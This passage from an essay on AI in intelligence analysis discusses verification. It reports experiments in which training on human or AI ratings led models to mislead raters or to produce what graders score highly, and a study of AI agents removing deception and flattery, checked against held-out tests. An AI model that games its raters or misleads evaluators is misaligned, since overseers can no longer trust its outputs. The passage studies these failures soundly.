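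Chandna and colleagues repeated one version of the experiment with a newer model, the full stories and several smaller corrections. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent in training, and the model no longer gained reward by becoming less accurate. When they removed most of each story again, accuracy hardly rose, but that pattern did not return, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation. They did not repeat the part with human judges or rerun the programming task, and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

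So the 2024 experiment is weak evidence about how ordinary training affects models. But its flaw, that the rating model never saw the stories, resembles the normal situation in intelligence, where policymakers rate reports without seeing the sources. If an agency trained its AI on those ratings, it would reward the reports that policymakers found convincing. Ratings from analysts who had read the sources and taken enough time would be safer.

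If AI raters replaced the human raters, the model would learn to produce what the AI raters score highly. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review of GPT-6.2 Astra, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) judges that the model is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one person's impression, but it is a good reason not to use the same AI reviewer both to train a model and to approve its drafts.

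### Why intelligence has no proof checker

Some mathematical proofs are also too long or difficult for most people to follow, but mathematicians can check them without relying on the author. They can write a proof in a formal language, such as Lean, and have a program check that every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps by fixed rules. The result does not depend on the author's reputation or on whether the author is a person or an AI.

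Machine-checked proofs still require some trust. People have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, since a program can correctly verify a proof of the wrong theorem. They also have to trust the checker. But the statement is usually far shorter than the proof, and the core of the checker can be small enough for experts to examine thoroughly.

Some other kinds of work allow a weaker check of this kind. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train a model out of faults such as deception and flattery. Public tests of those faults measured whether each method worked, so nobody had to trust the agents' reasons for choosing it. The best AI methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Because a method can do well on a test without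 fixing the fault, Chen, Wen and Kirchner also used a test they had held back and longer conversations with the model. They contrast this work with tasks where flawed human judgment lets errors pass undetected.

Intelligence analysis is mostly of that second kind. Its premises are reports from people who may be mistaken or lying, and its conclusions go beyond those reports. Even if the official is right that the port has cleared six berths, the navy may still keep its submarines where they are. New evidence can also overturn a sound judgment, but not a valid proof. The nearest thing to an external test is scoring forecasts against events, but the scores come too late for a reader who has to act, and many judgments can't be scored this way.

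Software can still check parts of an intelligence report, including its dates, quotations and arithmetic. A program can confirm that the ten reports in the earlier example make a move 80 percent likely on the stated assumptions, but not that the reports are independent or that the analyst weighted each one correctly. The calculation would pass even if the port official had made everything up.
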